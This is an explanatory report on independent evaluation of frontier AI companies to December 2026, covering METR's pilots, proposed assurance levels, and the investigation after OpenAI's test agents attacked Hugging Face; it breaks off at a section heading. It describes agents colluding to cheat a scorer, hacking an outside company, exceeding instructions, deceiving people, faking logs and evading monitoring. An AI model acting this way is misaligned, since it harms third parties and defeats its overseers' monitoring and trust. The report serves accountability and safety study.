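# Can independent evaluators of AI companies be set up and given access? The evidence to December 2026

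## What independent evaluation of an AI company involves

Independent evaluation of an AI company means an organisation outside the company assessing its models, safeguards or working practices. Such an organisation is usually called a third-party evaluator. Most attention falls on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. There are few evaluators. METR, a nonprofit, studies what AI systems can do when they act on their own. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour, Irregular tests cybersecurity skills, and the British and American governments have their own testing institutes. An evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the work, who grants access and who can withhold the report.

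The practical question has four parts: whether enough evaluators can be set up with the money and skill the work needs, whether companies will let them in, whether they may publish what they find, and whether companies respond by changing a model, delaying a release or fixing a safeguard. Success in one part does not guarantee success in the next. OpenAI has supported outside testing of unreleased models since GPT-4 and offers to pay every assessor, but the contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) require assessors to get written approval before they publish. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side."

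Outside testing began in 2023 as a short check before release, when a team at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. According to METR's *Updates*, the team left the center later that year and became METR, whose *Research* page dates its account of the tests to 17 March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI also thanked some forty individual testers and said that taking part did not imply endorsement of its deployment plans. Outside testing then became routine. The evaluations listed in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* include GPT-4o, o1, GPT-5 and, in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5. METR did most of these evaluations in partnership with the developers, tested the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen without any company involvement, and accepted no payment for any of the work. According to METR's *Evaluation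 reports*, the work was meant both to measure the models and to try out arrangements between developers and outside evaluators. In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that the time they were given had shrunk from weeks to days.

### Kinds of evaluation

Testing a model is the oldest and most common kind of evaluation. The evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software, and scores the results. A working exploit shows that the model can write one, but a failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because it might have succeeded with better prompting or more computing time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes deeper outside scrutiny, therefore treats the worst behaviour seen in a test as a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

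A developer may also ask an outsider to review its risk report, which is the developer's own argument about the dangers of its models and how it contains them. METR has done such reviews for Anthropic several times, most recently in November 2026 for a section on risks from automated research. A reviewer can find that a conclusion does not follow from the evidence or that an obvious experiment is missing, but cannot vouch for evidence that the company selected and nobody outside checked.

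OpenAI arranged something similar for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. Its staff had trained the model towards dangerous skills in biology and hacking, to estimate the most harm a malicious user could do with it. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so the assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results instead. OpenAI reports that it changed the procedure in response and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. METR, one of the assessors, published a summary of the recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so this is a fairly well documented case of a company acting on outside advice.

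In an audit of controls, the evaluator checks whether a company's claimed safeguards exist and work. If a company forbids its staff to use a new model until the model has passed certain tests, an auditor can compare the dates of the test results with the dates of first use, and re-run a sample of the tests. These checks can show that the company broke its rule, but not whether the rule was strict enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well as their own promises.

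An incident investigation examines something that has already gone wrong. If an AI agent (a system that takes actions on a computer without step-by-step instructions) has broken out of a test environment, investigators can read the logs and reconstruct what it did. But they depend on the logs surviving, and they learn little about how often other agents misbehaved unnoticed. In July 2026 METR set out the questions such an investigation should answer and the access it might require. In October it warned that AI systems could cover up their own misbehaviour, and urged companies to treat their logging tools as critical to security.

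### Types of access

What an evaluator can conclude depends heavily on what the company lets it see. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds some internal information, such as the reasoning text a model produces before its answer (its chain-of-thought) or the probabilities it uses to choose each word. White-box access gives the evaluator the whole model, including its weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves.

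Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe what each type of access permits. A tester who can only query the model has to guess which inputs might cause trouble, because there are too many to try them all. With full access, the tester can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a harmful answer, or train the model a little further to find out whether it has a hidden dangerous skill. They also describe "outside-the-box" access to source code, training data, documentation and the results of the company's internal tests. Companies worry that outsiders might leak the weights. One remedy the paper discusses is to let evaluators run any procedure on the model without being able to copy it.

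*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that evaluators need at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query a system, because queries test the actual system and so show how it behaves in practice. This is sound for the answers the evaluator received, but those answers are a less reliable guide to later behaviour. Chan told Axios that models increasingly learn when someone is evaluating them, and Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes swap in a weaker version under heavy load without telling the tester.

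The labels are also imprecise. Brundage and colleagues class chain-of-thought as gray-box in their glossary, yet include it in the nominally black-box access of their lowest assurance level. Readers of an evaluation can learn more from a list of what the evaluator saw than from the label.

Employee-level access is access to the company more than to the model. The evaluator has roughly the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work, and can read internal documents and question employees. This need not include the model's weights, which a company may keep from most of its employees. Brundage and colleagues set access comparable to that of trusted internal engineers as a long-term aim. Companies use the term "employee-level access" for different sets of rights, beginning with Anthropic's agreement with METR. A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI discusses work done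 from inside a developer as "embedded assessment".

### Why testing a released model misses internal risks

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing an AI model shortly before release comes too late to prevent some of the harm it can do. Testing before sale suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys, but an AI model can do harm while the company still keeps it to itself. Thieves can steal the weights, and an employee can misuse the model in secret. An agent that helps with the company's own research could sabotage that research or try to copy itself to outside computers, possibly while still in training.

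An evaluator also cannot learn about a company's internal models by querying the released one later, because they are different systems. Developers run many models at once, and Brundage and colleagues point out that these include research versions and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. For example, a company's public chatbot might refuse to write malicious code and have no access to the company's computers, while its engineers run a newer version without those refusals as an agent that can change the company's software. Questioning the chatbot would not reveal that the agent exists, what permissions it has or whether anyone monitors it. The evaluator would have to learn this from the company's records and staff.

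In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, has since written, Axios reports, that "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." METR's more careful position from 2025 seems better. It called pre-release testing insufficient but probably necessary, because outsiders can still abuse a released model for cybercrime or to learn about weapons. Querying a released model helps show what its users could do with it, but to assess dangers inside the company, an evaluator needs other evidence, much earlier.

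### The four AI Assurance Levels

Evaluations with such different access should not carry the same weight, and Miles Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish them. The proposal appeared with the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, founded to promote independent audits. A level expresses how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

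| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can detect | Readiness and cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model; limited non-public information; interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps and dangerous skills that standard tests bring out | Feasible now; $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; safety documents, incident and decision records; staff interviews across departments | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and practice that departs from policy in the areas sampled | Early to mid-2026; $1 million or more |
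| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Uncertain, possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Uncertain, possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

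The main difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Up to AAL-2, the auditor looks for mistakes and assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. From AAL-3 upwards, the auditor also looks for deception. The proposal recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The proposal describes its cost figures as loose guesses, and its dates for the upper levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. Several co-authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, which stand to gain from a market for audits. The proposal counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits, but concedes that some other professions would not call an engagement of that depth an audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety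 audits* (2026) compares AAL-1 to the outside tests that companies already use.

### One safety claim at each level

A developer that uses AI agents internally might claim that its monitoring would catch a misbehaving one. For this to be true, the monitoring system has to cover every agent the company runs and flag the misbehaviour, and someone has to act on the alert in time. The methods that Brundage and colleagues assign to each level would support quite different verdicts on this claim.

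At AAL-1, the evaluator would read the company's description of the monitor, look at its test results and interview the person in charge. After a few weeks, it could report that it had found no obvious inconsistency between the description and the documents. It would have to rely on the company's word that the monitor covers every agent.

Over several months at AAL-2, the evaluator could re-run a sample of the company's tests and plant misbehaviour it had designed itself. It would also confirm that the monitor it tested is the one in use, and read the records of past alerts to see whether anyone responded. If it planted 100 bad actions and the monitor flagged every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and that figure would hold only for actions like the planted ones. The evaluator could fairly conclude that monitoring worked well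 on the systems it sampled, but it would miss any agent that the company left out of the sample, by oversight or by design.

AAL-3 would largely close that gap. An evaluator with years of access to everything could compare records of computing use with the monitor's logs to find agents running unmonitored. It could repeat its tests whenever the company changed the model or the monitor, and withdraw its conclusion if the results got worse. It might then state that the monitor covers all significant agent activity and has kept catching the misbehaviour planted to test it. This assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs.

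At AAL-4 the evaluator would also check the logs, using cryptographic records, hardware inspections and teams that work independently of one another. It could conclude that the company is very unlikely to be hiding an unmonitored agent, even if the company were determined to hide one. It still could not promise that the monitor will catch the next agent, because that is partly a forecast about systems more capable than any the evaluator has been able to test. Deeper access to the company would not remove that uncertainty.

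## Four companies and one evaluator: METR's joint pilot of early 2026

In early 2026 METR assessed four rival companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a single exercise. It examined whether the AI agents that the companies used internally between 16 February and 16 March could start operating outside human control. METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

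In what it called a pilot, METR assessed each company as it stood in a particular month, whereas most earlier outside testing had dealt with one model shortly before its release. This allowed METR to consider models that the public had never used, and how the company used and monitored them. It could also repeat the assessment at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to launch a product.

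The pilot had no established procedure to follow, and no law obliged the companies to take part. METR asked them for a great deal of information, but on terms that made it fairly safe to provide. METR has acknowledged designing the process partly around its need to stay on good terms with the companies.

### How the assessment worked

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models. This included the raw chain-of-thought, so METR could see how a model approached a task as well as whether it succeeded.

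The companies also provided non-public information about what these models could do, how company staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was progressing. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the evidence included incidents of agents misbehaving that companies had reported privately to METR.

METR added its own tests of the agents, using four of its own benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks), two benchmarks from elsewhere, and eight open-ended challenges. It also drew on a separate exercise in which one of its researchers had worked inside Anthropic, so it had tested Anthropic's safeguards more directly than those of the other three companies.

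METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that left out the rest. A week before publication, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments, to make corrections or add information.

Each company could veto the publication of non-public facts about itself, but not the public report as a whole. If a company had told METR about an agent that ignored an instruction and then lied about it, for example, the company could have kept the incident out of the report. METR could still have taken the incident into account and told readers that its conclusion depended on something it was not free to disclose. But readers would not have known what had happened, so they could not have judged whether METR had interpreted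 it correctly.

The pilot seems closest to AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed. It took a few months and covered a wide range of internal information, but METR worked mainly from what the companies chose to share.

### What METR concluded

METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down, but METR expected this to change substantially in the coming months.

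The evidence for this was mixed. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

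METR says the companies' access let it put a limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed. This is a real gain, but the conclusion was only a judgement about what was plausible, with no probability attached, and it applied to a single month. METR published it nine weeks after that month ended, while predicting that the situation would get worse within months.

### The concessions

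METR disclosed its concessions to the companies in a footnote to its summary, where it wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability." The largest concession was that a company could leave for any reason, without public notice, until it first approved any of its non-public information for the report. METR delivered its private reports before asking for that approval, so a company could apparently read METR's findings about it and then decide whether to stay.

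This must have made the decision to join much easier. A company's lawyers could give METR access in February without having to predict whether they would be comfortable with the findings in May. Nobody had tried the process before, and without this option perhaps only one or two companies would have joined instead of four.

Readers therefore can't tell whether any other company started the pilot and left. If a fifth company had withdrawn after reading an alarming private report, METR's published report could be accurate about the other four and still make the industry look safer than it was. There is no evidence that this happened. METR does list Amazon, along with the four, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but it gives no dates, and the mention could easily refer to other work.

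Because companies could leave the pilot silently, METR risked losing a participant whenever it argued with one over a redaction, and the public would never have known why. METR says it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. This presumably made them more willing to share sensitive information with METR in February, since they could decide later whether to make it public. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which spared readers a long list of trivial deletions.

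But readers have to trust METR's judgement about what was relevant, which METR describes as subjective. METR reports that several interesting details supporting its main claims were deleted from the report without any note. The deletions left readers with less evidence for checking the conclusions and no way to tell where evidence had been removed, though they did not necessarily make the conclusions wrong or more favourable to the companies.

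METR has been more specific about redactions in other work. After it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, Lucas Sato of METR listed in an online discussion what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. Readers of that list could at least judge whether the omissions mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers knew to be cautious.

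METR says it also left out some unflattering claims about the companies that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the assessment. This is the easiest concession to defend, because a careful author would drop many such claims anyway, and a weak accusation would have given a company grounds to attack the whole report. But METR may have applied a stricter test to criticism than to praise, in which case the report could be slightly too favourable to the companies even if every sentence in it is true.

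Finally, METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. Each was sharing information about itself alongside direct competitors, and if METR had invited such comparisons, the company with the weakest safeguards would have had the most reason to leave.

For anyone who wanted to act on the report, this was probably the most damaging concession after the silent exit. Customers could not use the report to choose a safer supplier, and officials could not use it to decide which company to question first. Each company could assume that the worst of the overall conclusion applied to another company. METR could have told each company privately how it was doing, but a private warning creates less pressure than a published comparison.

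### METR's dependence on the companies

One reader argued in response to METR's summary that an evaluator needs its relationship with a company more than the company needs the evaluation. The terms of the pilot largely support this. If a company had withdrawn, METR would have lost part of its evidence and perhaps its chance of access next time, while the company would have lost nothing that the public could see.

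The imbalance arose because METR needs the companies' permission to examine their internal models. It accepts free access and computing credits from them, but no payment. This dependence is harder to remove than a financial one, which a donor could end by replacing the companies' money, because no donor can supply their internal models.

METR still published an uncomfortable conclusion about four of the most powerful companies in the industry. None of them had the right to stop it, as METR had already noted in the summary the reader was commenting on. Earlier agreements had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval, and it calls the change a "meaningful improvement". It stands by its conclusions despite the concessions, and it wants future assessments, its own or others', to follow clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor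 and to the public.

In the 2026 pilot, METR had raw reasoning from four companies' best internal models and control over its own report. Its position was weaker in 2023, when it did its first tests, on GPT-4 and Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it worked under non-disclosure agreements that left it with no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect decisions about releasing the models, and METR did not have enough access for a proper evaluation. It asked people not to describe that work as an audit.

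However, the companies did not apply the pilot's terms to all their later work with METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) began their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed a document from August, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review, though Anthropic made no redactions. By the time the review came out on 20 October, Anthropic had announced an agreement that lets METR publish assessments without prior approval, as CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports.

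The pilot also bears on an older disagreement about what was holding back outside evaluation. In an online discussion in 2024, an Anthropic employee wrote that he knew of no third party able to do a strong audit, and that such an audit seemed to him more like an imaginary option than something Anthropic was failing to do. A member of METR disagreed, saying that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. The member conceded that METR was short of capacity and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading company at short notice.

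The METR member thought this was especially true of work that took little labour, such as reviewing a company's proposed safety policy, going through a checklist of good practice, or placing one METR employee inside a company to observe. If a company agreed to an evaluation that METR then lacked the staff to do, METR would expect to say publicly that the failure was its own. Companies could therefore have offered access without being blamed for an evaluator's lack of staff.

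The events of 2026 mostly support METR's side of this argument. Once four companies agreed to share what was needed, METR completed a joint assessment in about three months. This is only one case, though, and METR did it at a fairly shallow level of assurance. The main constraint may also have since shifted from access to staffing. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, said in September 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers.

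### Plans for a second round

In May METR tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By December there was no public sign that a second joint round had begun. METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research covered only Anthropic. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported tests of public models. Such tests do not require companies to open their internal systems.

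METR may be preparing a second round or already running one privately. The first took about three months from the start of the assessment window to publication, so if METR opened another window in November, it might not publish the results until February 2027.

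## Outside investigators at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

METR's joint pilot documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents caused a far more serious incident when they broke into Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI then let outside researchers into its offices to study the agents' behavior. The researchers published much more about the agents than OpenAI did, but only on the questions and dates that OpenAI had agreed to.

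### The attack

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve hidden text as proof. OpenAI ran each agent in a separate environment, where it was supposed to work alone. But according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 7 and 13 July to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

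Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted on 21 July that the intruders were its own models, according to the blog post *seven hundred ais hacked hugging face for nothing* (2026). Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that OpenAI then announced it would work with METR on an outside assessment of the models' behaviour. OpenAI had missed the attack while it was happening, so an account by its own staff alone would probably have convinced few people.

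### Six days at OpenAI

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes Greenblatt as a staff member of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, who was contracting with METR. Redwood's copy of the report gives his post there as chief scientist. He was therefore both a contractor, as CNBC (2026) calls him, and a researcher from another nonprofit, as Mother Jones describes him.

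The researchers were originally due to spend two days at OpenAI. Reuters reports that they spent six days there over three visits, and that they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. In the end they had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and they also spoke to OpenAI staff. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back, since nothing in the published terms suggests that it had to.

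The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. It excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes. Almost all the data came from a single week. But OpenAI had said at the Black Hat security conference that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

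Readers of the report could therefore learn a great deal about the agents but not whether OpenAI had been careless. One critic in the LessWrong discussion of the report asked why nobody from outside was investigating how agents had gained administrator control over some of OpenAI's computers. The complaint seems fair, because a company's failure to notice this for weeks matters at least as much as the agents' reasons for doing it.

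Within these limits, the investigators learned a lot about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Early press coverage had said that the agents did this to steal the answers to their test. The investigators found that the agents had worked out a general way to produce the answers within hours, but judged that the automatic scorer might fail them for cheating. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it.

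The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* compares the outside investigators' 91-page report with the 38-page report OpenAI published at the same time. OpenAI's report covered the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth. The blogger TheZvi (2026) was far more impressed by the investigators' report, and wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's mostly confirmed what people already knew and left the most important questions open.

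### Using AI to read the records

Three people could not read all this material in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity in the incident. As usual, METR took no payment, but OpenAI covered the computing, which METR valued at about $400,000 at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

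The AI analysts made serious mistakes, and Wijk described their analysis as "very credulous". In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI that analysed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI to check, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. The investigators saw no evidence that either AI had played down the deception on purpose.

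This affects some findings more than others. The investigators could establish that the message board existed, and that hundreds of agents used it, without relying on an AI's judgment of motives. Their finding that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer, deserves less confidence because a lenient AI analyst would tend to miss the cases that contradict it.

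The records were another problem, because agents had deliberately faked the output of a command in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts. The investigators found that the fakes they saw were obvious trial runs, and they found no sign that agents had managed to alter the original transcripts for the week in question. Future investigators may face less obvious fakes or altered transcripts.

### What OpenAI could change

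OpenAI removed non-public information from the report before publication. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report.

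Another critic on LessWrong argued that the result "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could delete material and refuse access next time. That goes too far, because the investigators took no fee, published findings deeply embarrassing to OpenAI, and did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The terms also look better than those of METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published account of that evaluation.

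But the critic was right about OpenAI's leverage, and the investigators' own statement supports this. Readers also find it harder to allow for changes in emphasis and tone than for disclosed redactions, because nobody outside can tell how much blunter an earlier draft was.

### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, after OpenAI had named METR as the outside assessor, METR published a post on how independent researchers should investigate such incidents. It wanted them to find out which models were involved, which safeguards were active, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted them to examine the cause of the misbehaviour, including whether particular training runs had encouraged it, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

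The table compares the access METR thought a thorough investigation would need, according to The Decoder, with the access the investigators reported having at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal in July | The investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which was behind most of the activity |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, almost all from one week |
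| Interviews with staff | Conversations with staff, with OpenAI's help |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents, and ideally experiments that remove parts of that data | None reported; earlier incidents in training were out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators got fairly good evidence of what had happened, but little that explained why. They estimated, for example, that the intended method could not work on 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs. Setting agents impossible tasks may well have encouraged them to cheat. To test this, the investigators needed to give the main model a version of the test with only solvable tasks and see whether it still cheated, but they could not run that model.

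OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The precaution was understandable, since the model had just taken part in a large attack, but it also prevented anyone from finding out how readily the model would do the same again. OpenAI could perhaps have let the investigators run the model under close supervision on isolated computers, although the agents' escape from their test environments gave the company reason to be wary.

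METR's post had allowed for narrower initial investigations that would give the public basic facts sooner. The August investigation was a good example. Its report appeared about five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility, whereas a study of the causes might have taken months. But an initial investigation is a poor substitute for a full one, and OpenAI's agreement with the investigators did not provide for anything further.

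### The pilot on OpenAI's monitoring

Meanwhile, METR and Redwood were testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour. Each sent one researcher for a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. CNA reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the researchers worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

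The researchers found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including some that could have let agents avoid monitoring. OpenAI said the findings had helped it strengthen its safeguards, and it told the researchers that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected safeguards it was using. The researchers did not verify the fixes, so the public has only OpenAI's word that they work.

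OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public on 22 October, ten weeks after the pilot ended. The summary described the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find OpenAI monitoring system vulnerabilities*, the researchers said the pilot was not meant to give the public a full view of the system.

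There was a good reason to keep the details private: a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system could help an attacker, or an agent, evade it. That reason does not explain the ban on disclosing redactions, because saying that OpenAI had removed something important would not have revealed any weakness. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether major redactions were made, which was more than the pilot's terms allowed. METR and Redwood said they expected greater transparency in future evaluations.

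The pilot began on the day that OpenAI admitted its role in the attack. Arranging escorts and special devices takes time, so the parties had probably agreed to the pilot beforehand. METR had also published the results of a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March, which no comparable incident had prompted. Companies can evidently let outsiders examine their internal systems in ordinary times. Unlike the pilot's researchers, the Hugging Face investigators got the chance to publish in detail.

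### The dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

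Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

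Balesni gave a similar account of his exit call. He wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property, and denied sharing any. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

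OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It added, in a statement reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that its internal investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out, and said it was still committed to bringing in outside assessors. It did not say what information the researchers had mishandled.

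The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have considered something Korbak or Balesni told an evaluator a breach of its rules, while the researchers considered it part of their work. The dispute would then be about what employees may share, and OpenAI's denial that it had punished anyone for raising concerns would not settle it. The researchers may instead have done something unrelated that OpenAI has kept private, or the stated reason may have been a pretext, as they allege. Outsiders cannot tell which is true without the evidence from OpenAI's internal investigation.

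Korbak and Balesni both feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, when OpenAI included METR among four outside assessors in a new programme.

### Why evaluators need staff who will talk

An evaluator can ask only for records it knows about. If a company mistakenly gives it an incomplete set of logs, an engineer who mentions in conversation that a fuller set exists can save the evaluator from a wrong conclusion. Staff can also explain what an unfamiliar entry means, or mention that a safeguard described in a document does not yet cover every system.

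Employees may not speak freely even if a contract gives an evaluator the right to interview them. An employee who thinks he could be fired for a helpful remark may answer only the exact question or refer the evaluator to a lawyer. The evaluator would then learn less, probably without noticing. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to engage with outside groups and worried that someone would search their phones for messages with these groups. OpenAI disputed this description and said many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations.

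The fear could be real even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because the remaining staff do not know what the three did wrong. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in stopping leaks of trade secrets, but it could do so with less hindrance to evaluators by telling employees in writing which subjects they may discuss with an assessor and whom to ask when unsure.

### What the incident made possible

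The attack gave evaluators evidence that they could hardly have obtained otherwise. Researchers usually have to invent situations in which an agent might misbehave, without knowing whether it would act the same way outside a test. In this case, they could read the reasoning of agents that had attacked a real company. OpenAI also didn't control all the evidence. Hugging Face's own forensic analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, so OpenAI could not have played down the attack very far without contradicting that analysis.

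The publicity probably helped too. When an evaluator finds a problem in a routine assessment, the company can often keep it private. After 21 July the public knew that something had gone badly wrong, so OpenAI had more to gain from a credible account of it. But OpenAI also had a reason to keep the inquiry narrow, because a wider one could have exposed more of its mistakes.

This period of access was short. The investigators visited OpenAI in July and August and published on 26 August. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, by 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic were seeking strict editorial control over what future evaluators could publish. OpenAI replied that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

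Evaluators also cannot count on another incident to get them access again. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on her blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents at OpenAI had already tried to tamper with their records, and an undetected attack would not lead to an outside investigation.

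## Anthropic's three tiers of access and its agreement with METR

METR's access to Anthropic grew over about a year, mostly through routine reviews of the company's risk reports. In October 2025 METR was reading drafts and sending questions. By October 2026 six of its employees had laptops and office space at Anthropic, and the company had given up its veto over what they publish. But Anthropic kept the right to redact certain information, and in November it used a broader version of that right to remove most of METR's best evidence from a report.

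### The reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

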